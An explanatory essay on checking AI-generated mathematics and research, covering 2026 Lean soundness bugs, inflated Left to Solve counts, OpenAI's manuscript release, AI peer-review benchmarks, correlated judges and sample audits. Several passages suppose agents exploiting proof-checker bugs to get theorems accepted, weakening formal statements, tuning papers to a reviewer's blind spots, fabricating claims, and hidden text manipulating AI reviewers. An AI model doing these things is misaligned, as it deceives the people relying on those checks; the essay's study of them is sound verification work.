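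Evidence from software also points to translation by people or models as the source of errors, though software tasks are not theorems. *SpecGuard* (2026) is a tool that looks for broken programming tasks, in which the tests conflict with the written description. It translates the description into a Lean specification and checks whether the tests agree with it. In six runs over 349 tasks, it correctly detected 1,301 of 2,094 conflicts. An audit of 99 wrong verdicts traced 69 percent to the step that matches the specification with the tests, 20 percent to incorrect or overly narrow specifications, 8 percent to errors in transcribing the tests, and none to Lean's proof checking.

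### The bugs of summer 2026

Lean's own code can be wrong too. A soundness bug lets the kernel accept a proof of a false statement. Since anything follows from a falsehood, one such bug can be used to "prove" any theorem. Lean's developers fixed several soundness bugs in the summer of 2026.

On 22 July, Lean 4.32.1 fixed a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's release notes (2026). Hostile code could exploit the bug only by running in the same process as the kernel, where it already had more direct ways to cheat. The bug did not affect comparator.

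A more serious case followed on 25 July, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about a simple rule for generating numbers. It contained no placeholder and passed the check only because the kernel mishandled certain nested definitions. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a small proof of a contradiction and reported it. The developers say they pushed a fix within an hour, in an account skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

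This bug got past comparator as well. Nanoda did not have it, but the notes for Lean's 28 July 2026 release warn that one proof could exploit both the kernel bug and an unrelated bug in nanoda. Kumar had demonstrated this using a nanoda bug that the maintainers had just fixed.

Version 4.33.1 followed on 21 August with a longer list of fixes. The table shows the main faults fixed in the three releases and the tools that were unaffected, according to Lean's release notes.

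| Fixed in | Fault | Tool that was not fooled |
|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1 | Hostile code could interfere with the kernel from inside the same process | comparator |
| 4.32.2 | The kernel skipped a check on some nested definitions | nanoda |
| 4.33.1 | Stored comparisons made a result depend on the order of earlier ones | nanoda |
| 4.33.1 | A counter could overflow and corrupt memory on machines with at least 18 GB free | nanoda |
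| 4.33.1 | The kernel misjudged whether some terms were propositions | probably lean4lean, a third checker |

The last row matters most for anyone who relies on two checkers, because Nanoda also accepted the false proof. The two programs had the same weakness even though different people had written them. The August release also added a defensive check on rules that the kernel generates for itself, which it had previously accepted without checking.

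In September, the security firm Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), a short bogus proof that Lean displayed with its blue check marks. The proof exploited a fault outside the kernel, in a low-level function for cutting up strings of text. The fault affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and the developers patched it in the first release candidate of 4.34.0.

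These bugs are a poor reason to distrust Lean proofs in general. The known exploits are carefully constructed, and an ordinary proof is unlikely to trigger one by accident. But AI systems helped find most of them. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported one of the August bugs using the company's internal models, and an OpenAI agent then wrote two working exploits. An agent that can find such a bug when asked might also find one while trying to get a difficult theorem accepted. A note that relies on Lean should therefore give the version used. When the developers fix a bug, anyone can recheck the old proof on the repaired version, which is far easier than having a referee read a paper again.

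### Left to Solve

On 26 November 2026, Guillaume Baud, an 18-year-old engineering student in France, opened a website called Left to Solve. It lists open mathematical problems and invites people to send AI agents to work on them. An agent's owner pastes one line into a program such as Claude Code or Codex. The agent, running on the owner's computer, then picks a problem and submits a proof, which the site compiles in Lean. Agents can also split a hard problem, with one proving that the conjecture follows from several smaller statements and others trying to prove those statements.

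The front page of Left to Solve carried these counts on the day it opened:

| Category | Count |
|---|---|
| Open problems with a Lean statement | 1,939 |
| Open problems still waiting for a Lean statement | 55,471 |
| Known results still without a Lean proof | 1,986 |
| Lean proofs accepted | 368 |
| Open problems solved | 0 |

At that point, all the accepted work had gone into other things, mostly Lean proofs of results that mathematicians already knew, which are useful but are not discoveries. Since midnight, the agents of 119 people had submitted 520 proofs, of which 357 passed. Lean could not yet check answers to 97 percent of the open problems because nobody had written formal statements of them.

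The running total of solved problems spread through the news. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *全球AI数学大会战！48小时攻破2400道难题，幕后竟是18岁少年* (2026), reported 42 open problems solved on the first day, then 860, 909, 1,557 and finally more than 2,400 within 48 hours. It also said that a proof that compiles is 100 percent correct. The same article reported that agents submitted 241 proofs, of which 1,126 passed. This is impossible, so somebody clearly copied the figures without checking them. On 29 November, the Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Во Франции запустили сайт Left to Solve для решения 60 тыс. математических* (2026), wrote that the site had found and verified solutions to almost 2,000 problems, most of them from the OEIS. By 1 December, the figure had reached Tom's Guide, a mainstream consumer site, in *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a single weekend*.

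In *SP-03* (2026), the computer scientist Richard DeMillo, who writes the blog Number 10, looked at the site on 2 December, when the press figure stood at 2,616. He found that thousands of the accepted proofs still needed someone to judge them, and that many already counted as answers to the wrong mathematical question, though he does not say how many.

The site's own figures show that the total cannot mean what the headlines claimed. Only 1,939 open problems had a Lean statement on opening day, so the total of 2,616 must include known results, or problems that gained a formal statement during the rush, when few people could have had time to check the wording. The number of open problems on the front page also fell from 57,410 to 45,232 in six days. That drop of 12,178 is more than four times the number of supposed solutions, so most of the missing problems must have left the list for some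 other reason.

The proofs can still have value. One agent, running Claude Opus 5.5, used 37 lines of Lean to prove a conjecture about an OEIS sequence that had been open since 2011, according to 新智元. Chaudhuri and colleagues had already proved dozens of OEIS conjectures by May, and hundreds of agents running newer models could well prove many more in a weekend. But the 新智元 article also highlights an agent's submission on the Duffin–Schaeffer conjecture, which two mathematicians proved in 2019.

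Left to Solve made most of the right distinctions. Its front page separated open problems from known results, and its menu linked to a list classifying each proof by kind of result and to a "graveyard" of returned attempts. It also promised contributors a permanent record as the first person to solve a problem, saying that "no one can take it away" because Lean had checked the proof. Lean's check shows that the proof is valid, but the proof solves the problem only if the formal statement matches the problem. A reviewer could find in an afternoon that it doesn't, and the contributor would lose the credit.

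### How much of OpenAI's release Lean has checked

The figures for OpenAI's 722 manuscripts are similarly confusing because people have counted different things. Leech and colleagues report that 42 percent have a complete Lean proof. Two days after the release, *OpenAI et les maths* (2026), on the French site Actu Alt Plus, reported that 162 of the 722 manuscripts, or 22 percent, had been verified in Lean. In November, Xena counted 290 theorems with Lean code of some kind and put the share of papers with code at around 45 percent.

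These figures are compatible if some count manuscripts and others count the 372 sets of results. Of the 372 sets, 42 percent is 156, and 162 would be 44 percent, so Actu Alt Plus probably counted sets, although it refers to manuscripts. Xena's 290 is 40 percent of the 722 manuscripts, which fits a count of papers. Applying the 42 percent to the manuscripts would give about 300, but that is a count of papers, not discoveries. This explanation is an inference from the arithmetic.

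| Figure | What it most likely counts |
|---|---|
| 42 percent, about 156 | Sets of results with a complete Lean proof |
| 162 | The same sets, in a slightly different count |
| 290 to 325 | Manuscripts with any Lean code, complete or not |
| about 252 | Manuscripts whose Lean code at least states the main theorem |

The last row comes from Xena's further finding that in about 38 of the 290 cases, the Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did. One paper has a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4. That corollary is an impressive result in itself, but someone who saw the Lean file and the title together would assume that Lean had checked the conjecture.

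Somewhat more than two fifths of OpenAI's results are machine-checked, meaning that their formal statements are proved. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that these statements match the original problems. A month later, Xena noted that people had still not run its tests systematically, though it saw no reason to expect failures. The record so far supports this view, since the three papers that OpenAI withdrew had a sign error and none of them came with Lean code.

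An earlier and smaller release was easier to check. When OpenAI published its ten results in August, it included a file that helps readers match each theorem to its formal statement. noze, in *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, found no placeholders or extra axioms in the ten main files. The placeholder "sorry" does appear in other files in the repository, which deliberately give the statements without proofs so that anyone can use comparator to test OpenAI's proofs against those statements.

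An announcement can mislead readers even when the proof is correct and its Lean statement matches the paper. Formalising OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and checking it in Lean took 17 hours. When Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote about it in September, mathematicians were still reviewing whether the Lean statement matched the mathematical claim. That claim concerns a fluid driven by an outside force, but most people use "the Navier–Stokes problem" to mean the version without one, so a reader who sees only a headline could be wrong about what was proved.

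Some mathematicians want more than a certificate from a proof assistant. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), published on the site Proofs and Prompts, Benjamin Friedman says he believes theorems that Lean has verified but considers this belief an appeal to authority. He describes a proof as a dialogue between someone who makes a claim and a sceptic who resists it. Lean automates the sceptic's role, but mathematicians also sharpen their intuitions by doubting, and a certificate does not do this for them. He therefore does not consider himself to know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them. His argument is good on what mathematicians need in order to understand their field but weaker on whether the theorems are true, since a person reading a 199-page proof is far more likely to miss an error than Lean's kernel is.

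### Recording whether the statements match

Lean cannot establish by itself that a formal statement matches the claim in a paper, however much the software improves. The paper's sentence is not a formal object, so the kernel cannot compare the code with it. If someone formalises the sentence again for comparison, the same question arises about the new version. People can still collect evidence of a match by looking for an example that meets the conditions, deriving known consequences from the formal statement, or asking two people to formalise the claim separately and then prove in Lean that their versions are equivalent.

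The simplest safeguard is to settle the formal statement before anyone starts on the proof. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) described a proposal by Elliot Glazer to give every formalised open problem its own standalone file. Anyone could then paste a proposed solution into Lean's online editor and see at once whether it compiles, changes the statement or assumes extra axioms. This prevents an agent from weakening the problem without anyone noticing, but it doesn't help if the original file contains an error, which would affect every agent that used it.

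Existing papers need a different approach. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (Venturim, Silva and colleagues, 2026) presents LeanTrail, a tool that goes through a paper's definitions, lemmas and theorems and records how the Lean code handles each one. For every item, it picks the 20 most similar pieces of code by comparing words and names. A language model then assesses whether any of them makes the same statement, a related but different one, or neither. A separate program traces every dependency to look for unfinished proofs. The model isn't given the result of that search, so it can misjudge a statement but cannot cause an unfinished proof to be recorded as complete.

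LeanTrail then gives each item one of five labels. "Formalized" means the statement matches and the proof is complete. "Statement only" means the statement matches but the proof is unfinished or its status is unknown. "Partial" means the two statements differ materially. "Blueprint only" means the item appears in the project's written plan but has no matching code. "Missing" means the tool found nothing.

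One project, on sets of numbers without evenly spaced triples, shows why a single completion percentage would mislead. The paper's Theorem 1 requires one constant that works in every case. The Lean version allows a different constant for each case, which is a weaker claim. Lemma 7 is stated faithfully in Lean, but its proof depends on something unfinished. A progress report could count both results as done, even though Theorem 1 needs a new Lean statement and Lemma 7 still needs a complete proof.

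To measure accuracy, two people familiar with Lean jointly labelled 98 items from three projects. LeanTrail's labels matched theirs on 91.8 percent of the items with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge and 92.5 percent with GPT-6 Sol. A tool that labelled every item "Missing" would have scored 51 percent. Only seven items were truly "Formalized", and the two models performed very differently on these.

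Gemini recognised 86 percent of the formalized items, but 17.9 percent of its "Formalized" labels were wrong. GPT-6 Sol never gave that label wrongly, but it was so strict that it recognised only 52 percent of the formalized items, marking faithful statements down for harmless differences such as a rounded threshold. GPT-6 Sol is much more useful to a reader deciding what to believe, because its mistakes lead to some extra checking, while Gemini's would lead people to trust that a theorem had been formalized when it had not. But seven items from three projects are too few to show that GPT-6 Sol would avoid wrong "Formalized" labels across hundreds of papers.

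Venturim and colleagues advise that a person confirm every "Formalized" label before relying on it. LeanTrail makes that quicker by showing the formal statement next to the paper's, along with the candidates it rejected and the reasons. However, the search for unfinished proofs looks only for "sorry", so a theorem that rests on an axiom the project invented would still count as complete. The reader has to run `#print axioms` to detect such an axiom.

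## Reviewing what a proof assistant cannot check

Most of what agents post has no formal proof, and much of it could not have one. A Lean check cannot establish that a simulation used the right boundary conditions, that a cited paper contains the result credited to it, or that nobody published the same idea decades ago. Such claims need other checks, and it makes sense to start with those that take the least effort. An operator can rerun the computation, have a fresh agent from another developer look for faults, search for earlier work, and only then ask experts to check a random sample of the claims that pass. This order keeps experts from wasting time on a number that the note's own code does not reproduce.

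### Rerunning the computation

A useful rerun starts on a clean machine with only the files that readers will get. An agent runs the code from the beginning and compares each number in the note with the output. This exposes numbers that came from an older version of the program or that no program produced. The agent should also change an input that ought to affect the result and check whether it does.

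Rerunning the code does not reveal a fault in it, because the rerun repeats the fault. Another agent can check the few numbers on which a conclusion depends by writing its own program from the note's description, without seeing the original. If the answers differ, something is wrong with one of the programs or with the description.

Researchers have rarely checked each other this way, since a rerun can take a person days or weeks. Gusev and Bernal Neira compile the results of past attempts. In 2018, Victoria Stodden and colleagues reported that they had requested the data and code behind 204 papers in *Science* and could reproduce the results of only 26 percent. Agents can attempt a rerun with much less human effort. In 2026, Haonan Huang had an agent redo selected calculations from 111 published papers in computational physics, and it raised substantive concerns about roughly two fifths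 of them. These concerns are not necessarily errors, but other physicists could already cite the papers.

An agent's objection can also be mistaken. Yoel Inbar and David Tannenbaum compared an agent's audit of 340 statistical claims with a human one. The two agreed on 86 percent of the claims, and a further check of the disagreements found errors in both audits.

Agents have more trouble catching a program that runs perfectly but doesn't do what the paper describes. Olaf Willner and David Yanagizawa-Drott found that automated verifiers caught nearly all planted execution failures when they had the logs, but fewer mismatches between paper and code. In a study of 72 student research projects, agents reliably caught problems with code and data but missed problems of interpretation, so someone still has to read the note.

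### What a fresh agent can find

In agent review, the reader is an agent that took no part in the work and has no memory of it. An agent that helped write the note may have carried one misreading through every file, and so would not notice it. Using another company's model also helps, because models tend to favour their own output. Text hidden in a document can manipulate an AI reviewer, so the operator should give the reviewer only what a person would see.

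A review is also more reliable if nobody has used the reviewer to improve the draft. Google's ScientistTwo consults an AI reviewer while it works, and that reviewer accepted 92 percent of the finished papers. Another AI reviewer, which the developers had kept out of the process, accepted 72 percent. The second reviewer may simply be stricter, but a system that revises its papers to satisfy one reviewer will also adapt them to what that reviewer overlooks. The Purdue drafts have a milder form of this problem. Their prompt called for rounds of review until one found no major issue, so every finished draft passed its final round, whether the agents had fixed every major issue or the last five reviewers had missed one.

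The instructions given to an AI reviewer can greatly affect how many errors it finds. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and tested twelve AI reviewers. Claude Code found 29 percent of the astrophysics errors when given a one-sentence request for a referee report, and 61 percent when given detailed instructions, with the same model and tools. It ran no code after the short request, but wrote and ran 21 scripts when given the detailed instructions.

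Even then it never opened any of the cited papers, although it had access to them. The team's own reviewer, Skepthical, has to retrieve and read the sources. It found 47 percent of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 27 percent. In machine learning this advantage disappeared, probably because the models' training had covered that literature better. The table compares Skepthical with GPT-5.5, which had the same detailed instructions but no tools.

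| Planted error | Astrophysics, GPT-5.5 | Astrophysics, Skepthical | Machine learning, GPT-5.5 | Machine learning, Skepthical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 18% | 47% | 58% | 53% |
| Numbers | 80% | 80% | 91% | 91% |
| Mathematics | 76% | 74% | 91% | 78% |
| General, from typos to contradictions | 73% | 82% | 84% | 84% |
| All | 61% | 71% | 81% | 77% |

Zubeldia and colleagues also ran the reviewers on clean copies. For most systems, fewer than 10 percent of the objections were clearly false, but among objections to the mathematics, 30 percent were false in astrophysics and 67 percent in machine learning. An agent that changes an equation merely because a reviewer objected could easily damage a sound paper. Automated judges and tools produced these verdicts. The team compared them with a person's verdicts only for detections in one paper, where the two agreed in 127 of 132 cases.

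The overall result was similar for psychology papers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten papers. GPT-5.5 found 71, for about 30 cents a paper. The commercial service Refine.ink found only 57 and cost about 50 dollars a paper, but it found the most errors that no other system caught. Together, the systems found 93, and the seven they missed were omissions. Litvak had deleted one paper's preregistration details and its statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged either deletion. A reviewer with a checklist of what papers in the field should contain would be more likely to notice such omissions.

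*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested review systems on papers from eight fields with planted errors. The best system found 71.6 percent of the errors. The researchers also opened a reviewer to the public. Its comments received 1.44 likes for every dislike, and users complained mostly about false alarms and trivial points.

Newer models have since replaced the ones in all three tests, so current reviewers may well find more errors. The harder problem is that planted errors may not resemble real ones. Nobody knows how common each kind of error is in real papers, so a reviewer that finds 80 percent of planted errors could find a much smaller share of the errors that matter.

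### How human reviewers compare

Detection rates of 70 or 80 percent look better beside those of human reviewers. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe three trials in which researchers inserted errors or weaknesses into a manuscript:

| Reviewers | Inserted | Found on average |
|---|---|---|
| 221 | 8 weaknesses | 2 |
| 203 | 10 major errors | about a third |
| 522 | 9 major errors | 2.6 |

In the first trial, 16 percent of the reviewers found no problems. In the trial with 203 reviewers, 68 percent missed that the results did not support the conclusions. Short training packages helped only a little. Reviewers of the same manuscript also agree only weakly with each other. Across 48 studies, two standard measures of agreement averaged 0.34 and 0.17, on scales where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

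These trials are from 1998 and 2008 and used different papers and errors, so their percentages are not directly comparable with those for AI. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) summarises a more direct comparison by Kim and colleagues, in which 45 scientists assessed reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0 percent and the top-rated human review 48.2 percent on a measure of whether criticisms were correct, important and well supported.

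A reviewer can make good criticisms of a paper and still misjudge it as a whole. In a test called MLReplicate, automated review accepted 10 of 37 papers written by AI systems, and human reviewers then found fabricated or unsupported claims in accepted papers. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* reports such claims in 59 percent of accepted papers, which is impossible with ten papers but would match 22 of the 37. Whatever the correct share, an automated "accept" is weaker evidence than a list of specific checks that the paper passed.

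### Why nine reviewers can be worth two

An agent's review can cost less than a dollar, so ordering nine of them is affordable. But models often make the same mistakes, so extra reviewers catch fewer errors than they would if their mistakes were independent. Suppose each reviewer misses 30 percent of errors. If their mistakes were independent, two reviewers would both miss 9 percent (0.3 × 0.3), and nine would all miss about 0.002 percent.

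Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven developers. The calculation uses a formula from survey sampling:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges count as nine votes if they err independently (*r* = 0) and as one if they always err together (*r* = 1). On RewardBench, a test in which judges choose the better of two answers, *r* was 0.44, so the effective number of votes was 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44), or 1.99. On the main test, which asks how two sentences are logically related, *r* was 0.391 and the effective number was 2.18.

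More judges would hardly have helped. As *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1/*r*, so at a correlation of 0.44 even a thousand judges are equivalent to fewer than 2.3 independent ones. On the main test, five judges provided 90 percent of the independent information that nine did. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time.

Choosing models from different companies helped only a little. On Kohli's main test, the average correlation was 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different ones. Better models do not solve the problem either. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were worth about 1.4 independent votes.

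Adding weaker models makes a panel more independent, but not necessarily more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small ones, the panel's effective number of independent votes was 3.8, but its majority verdict was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the three strong models alone. The effective number measures how much independent information is in an average of votes, not the chance that a majority is wrong or that every reviewer misses the same error.

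If two reviewers each miss a share *p* of errors, both will miss a share *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.44, this is 18 percent, twice the figure for independent reviewers. For larger groups, the share that every reviewer misses also depends on how their misses overlap. The table shows two possibilities with the same *p* and *r*. In one, errors range smoothly from easy to hard to catch, following a beta distribution. In the other, the reviewers either all catch or all miss each of 44 percent of the errors, and they review the rest independently.

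| Reviewers | All miss, if independent | All miss, if difficulty varies smoothly | All miss, if they act as one on 44% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 18% | 18% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 9% | 13% |
| 9 | 0.002% | 5% | 13% |

Litvak's results show the same pattern in actual paper review. If his eleven systems missed errors independently, all of them would miss the same error about once in 6,500 cases, but they all missed seven out of 100. Running the same model three times uncovered no additional errors, which suggests that reviewing a draft with five copies of one model may find few errors that a single copy would miss.

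Still, an operator can act on a valid objection that only one reviewer of a paper raised, without putting it to a vote. This is why pooling raised Litvak's total from 71 errors to 93. But reading all the comments takes time. His systems produced 3,641 of them on ten papers, or 364 per paper before duplicates are removed. At five minutes each, one paper's comments would take 30 hours to read. That is nearly four eight-hour days, while Gusev and Bernal Neira allow an expert three days to check an entire item.

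Two or three reviewers that work differently are therefore a better choice than nine similar ones. One can recompute the numbers, another can open every cited source, and a third can look for missing information. Using models from two companies, as Gusev and Bernal Neira did, reduces the correlation between the reviewers' errors but doesn't eliminate it.

### Searching for earlier work

None of these checks shows that a result is new. A correct theorem from 1981 will pass them all.

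Automated searches do well when the earlier result appears in a single source within the collection they search. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a benchmark with planted earlier claims, in which a retrieval tool found every exact copy, nearly all paraphrases and about three quarters of the results spread across several papers, with no false alarms. Another tool missed an earlier source because its index did not include it. On a harder benchmark covering three million papers, the models found under a tenth of the difficult targets, and searching full texts worked clearly better than searching the open web.

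Models also give poor reasons for correct verdicts. When researchers gave 18 models a paper and a possible earlier source, the models judged the overlap fairly well, and better for problems than for methods. But the passages they quoted often did not support their explanations. A bare verdict of "new" is therefore not very useful. The searching agent should list the closest earlier results, quote the relevant passage from each and explain the difference, so that an expert can check the comparison in minutes.

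The agent should also record which collections it searched, which search terms it used and the date. Older papers may describe the same object under another name, and a relevant paper may be behind a paywall. A search can establish only that the result was not found in those collections by that date.

### Auditing a random sample

Agents can do all of this for every item in a batch, but experts don't have the time. Reviewing the 53 items in the Purdue corpus would take one expert an estimated 160 working days, at three days each, and agents produced them in a few weeks. If a similar run took a month, or 20 working days, eight experts would have to review full time to keep up.

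Factories that produce more than anyone can inspect check a random sample, and Gusev and Bernal Neira propose doing the same for agent review. The operator first freezes the batch and lists every claim that the agents' review accepted. Someone then writes down what will count as an error, including how to classify a valid proof of the wrong statement. After that, a random number generator picks the claims that experts will check. If the agents or the author choose them, the result is weak evidence about the rest.

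Listing a paper's claims takes work when they are scattered through prose. Ma proposes that authors publish a "blueprint" with each paper, a graph that links every claim to its evidence, assumptions and definitions. Anyone could then check a single claim without reconstructing the whole argument.

Suppose experts check 60 claims and find no errors. If 5 percent of the claims in the batch were wrong, the chance of drawing 60 correct ones would be 0.95 to the power of 60, or about 4.6 percent. The experts can therefore conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that the error rate is below about 5 percent. When a sample contains no errors, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of claims checked, so showing that the rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 claims.

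If the experts find three errors in a sample of 60 claims, the best estimate of the error rate is 5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 1 to 14 percent. In a batch of 2,000 claims, about 20 to 270 of the 1,940 unchecked claims would then be wrong. Correcting the three errors barely changes the batch's error rate, so the operator has to find out what caused them, look for the same fault in the other claims, and then draw a new sample.

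If checking a claim takes half a day, which is only a guess, checking 60 would take 30 working days instead of 160. The saving is smaller if the claims come from a few papers, because errors cluster. The formula for correlated judges applies here too. Ten claims from each of six papers, with a correlation of 0.2 between claims in the same paper, give about as much information as 21 independent claims, so finding no errors would only put the error rate below about 13 percent. Drawing each claim from a different paper avoids most of this loss.

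The calculation also assumes that experts recognise every error. If they catch 70 percent of the wrong claims, the limit after a clean sample of 60 rises from 5 to 7 percent. If they catch 30 percent, about the same share as reviewers caught in the trials, it rises to 16 percent. Experts who spend half a day on one claim should do better than that, and an auditor can check whether they do by slipping a few known errors into the sample.

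A sample cannot show that any particular unchecked claim is right. It is also unlikely to catch a rare but serious mistake: if one claim in 2,000 is dangerously wrong, a sample of 60 has a 3 percent chance of including it. Any claim that could cause harm, or that many later results depend on, needs its own check whatever the audit finds. Sampling claims also misses whatever the authors left out, and every reviewer in Litvak's test missed this kind of fault.

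The error rate applies to one batch, from one set of models, in one field, so the note should include those details. Gusev and Bernal Neira want fields to repeat the audit whenever the models change. They would let agents take over a type of checking once audits show that agents judge no worse than people, and return it to people if a later audit shows otherwise.

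## Deciding whether to publish, and stating what has been checked

A sample audit can estimate how much of a batch is wrong, but no expert will have read most of the claims. The people who ran the agents can hold those claims back until somebody reads them, or publish them now and state which checks they have passed. Researchers disagree about which is right, but their positions are closer than their language suggests.

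### The case for releasing everything

Gusev and Bernal Neira considered keeping the Purdue corpus private, reviewing it and then publishing the good parts in the usual way. They estimated that the last item would have waited more than seven months. The queue would have grown during that time because the agents are still running.

Delaying publication can hurt other people too. Agents in the corpus found two places where a paper already online fails in its analysis of a quantum optimisation method. The paper's authors told Gusev and Bernal Neira that they knew of at least one error and were preparing a revision. No correction was public when the agents ran, so anyone relying on the analysis had no warning.

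Publishing only the results that survive review would also hide how many failed. Releasing the whole corpus lets outsiders judge the review process as well as the results.

Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that the present system offers no honest way to publish agents' work that no person has checked. A researcher can publish it as though a person had checked it, which is false, or hold it back, which wastes any sound results. They want journals, preprint servers and funders to accept releases in which every claim has a checking status: machine-checked, reviewed by agents, audited by sampling, or reviewed by a person. They accept that readers will find errors and associate those errors with their names, and that some journals will refuse drafts that are already public.

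They make an exception for results that are dangerous because they are correct. Ordinary review covers correctness, novelty and usefulness, so such a result would pass. They want a separate check on whether to produce or release it at all.

### The case against mass release

In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) attack OpenAI's October release, using a position they first took in 1979 with the computer scientist Alan Perlis. They hold that a theorem becomes accepted knowledge when mathematicians read its proof, criticise it and reuse its ideas. In their view, posting a file does not start this process. It is not the same as submitting a result to a community, and it does not oblige anyone to read the file.

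DeMillo and Lipton mainly argue that generating a proof now costs almost nothing, but working out whether it matters still takes the time of a limited number of mathematicians. A company that posts 722 manuscripts leaves that work to others. DeMillo and Lipton say the producer should have to show that a result is significant. As a test, they propose that the company pick one theorem, submit an abstract to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, and send someone who can explain the result, defend its definitions and take questions. The society accepts all reasonable abstracts, but a speaker who presents nonsense loses reputation.

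Other critics objected to the release more broadly. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) included the line "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, replied by imagining the mathematician G. H. Hardy saying the same to Ramanujan, the self-taught mathematician who wrote to him from India. This answers the objection that nobody asked for the work, but not the argument about attention, because Hardy had only one letter to read, while the release contained 722 manuscripts.

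Some of the harm would remain even if every result were correct. The mathematician Terence Tao argues in *Math 2.0* (2026) that solving problems was a good stand-in for the deeper goals of mathematics while proofs were scarce, and that pursuing it blindly now does damage. According to EconoTimes' *Terence Tao Says OpenAI Math Release Disrupted Junior Researchers' Work* (2026), he has also said that OpenAI's release disrupted some junior researchers' projects and could discourage people from sharing problems they hope to work on. Stating what has been checked, for example that Lean verified the proof, doesn't help a student whose thesis problem has just been solved.

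Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, adds that answers cannot be separated from understanding, because people who lack understanding cannot work out which answers they need. DeMillo and Lipton go further, and overstate the case, by saying that a manuscript from which a student can learn nothing has a utility of effectively zero. Leech and colleagues point out that OpenAI's theorem about the zeros of the zeta function turns many results that depended on an unproved assumption into unconditional ones. Someone who uses those results needs the theorem to be true, whether or not its proof teaches them anything.

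### What the two sides really disagree about

Mark Hahnel, who founded the research repository Figshare, takes both arguments seriously. In *What's so wrong with everyone and anyone publishing "research"?* (2026), he imagines 1,000 papers with 100 useful contributions, and then 100,000 papers with 1,000 useful contributions. The useful share falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, but there is ten times as much useful work.

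Whether readers are better off depends on how they find useful papers. Someone who picks papers at random has to read about 10 to find a useful one in the first collection and about 100 in the second. At three working days per paper, that takes about 30 working days in the first collection and 300 in the second.

Good labels could reverse this. Suppose that checks pass 90 percent of the useful papers and 5 percent of the rest (both figures are invented), and that readers open only papers that passed. Of the 5,850 papers that passed, 900 would be useful, or about one in every six or seven, which is better than in the original collection. But if the checks pass 20 percent of the rest, 20,700 papers remain and only one in 23 is useful. A check for correctness alone may do even worse, because a trivial theorem passes it as easily as an important one.

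Hahnel wants to make the status of every contribution "visible and portable", and wants AI to help authors check their work before they ask anyone else to. He also concedes that if he generated a theory of gravity he could not assess and uploaded it for physicists to judge, he would be asking for their work and attention, and he could generate another twenty before they finished the first.

The participants in this dispute disagree about who has to do the first piece of work, but none of them wants to stop outsiders from posting or thinks that posting certifies anything. DeMillo and Lipton want a person who understands the result to come forward with it, which would mean releasing results only as fast as people can understand them. Gusev and Bernal Neira could not meet that condition for most of their corpus. They also distrust human sign-off as a safeguard, because a person can now sign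 off on far more than they have read, and outsiders can't tell whether that person reviewed the work.

An operator can largely satisfy both sides by deciding separately what to deposit and what to announce. The whole batch can go into a repository that people and agents can search, with a record for every claim. The operator then announces only the few results that somebody is ready to explain and defend. Explanations of the others can follow later. In *A living scientific record*, Gubinelli (2026) argues for a system of this kind, in which results, reviews, comparisons and simplified accounts stay connected, and journals are one of several ways to select from them. This arrangement does not answer Tao's objection, because a result deposited without an announcement can still end somebody's project.

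### What to record for each claim

The four labels that Gusev and Bernal Neira propose are a start, but a label that names only the type of check is too coarse. Every result in their runs had to pass an agent's review, so both the mistaken count of 269 certified bounds and the corrected count of 203 would have qualified as "reviewed by agents". To tell the two apart, a reader needs to know what the reviewers examined and what they found.

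The record should begin with the claim, written as a single sentence that is either true or false, followed by every assumption it depends on. Ma observes that papers often put limitations in a separate paragraph and never connect them to the claims they qualify. His blueprints would make those connections explicit, with links such as "supports" and "contradicts". Breaking an argument into separate claims takes expert judgement, but if the author does it once, each reader doesn't have to repeat it.

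Each check needs its own entry stating who or what did it, the version of any software used, and the outcome. Checks that nobody has done need entries too. Epoch AI records different checks separately for its collection of open problems. A problem's page shows when a verification program has accepted an AI solution, but the solution counts in the headline chart only after a mathematician has confirmed it (Epoch AI, *About FrontierMath*, 2026).

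In August, OpenAI published a file that matches its theorems with their Lean statements, and this file comes close to a usable record. According to noze, it also lists the axioms behind each of the twelve main results and gives the review status as "agent-reviewed". The status is much more informative with the list of axioms than it would be alone.

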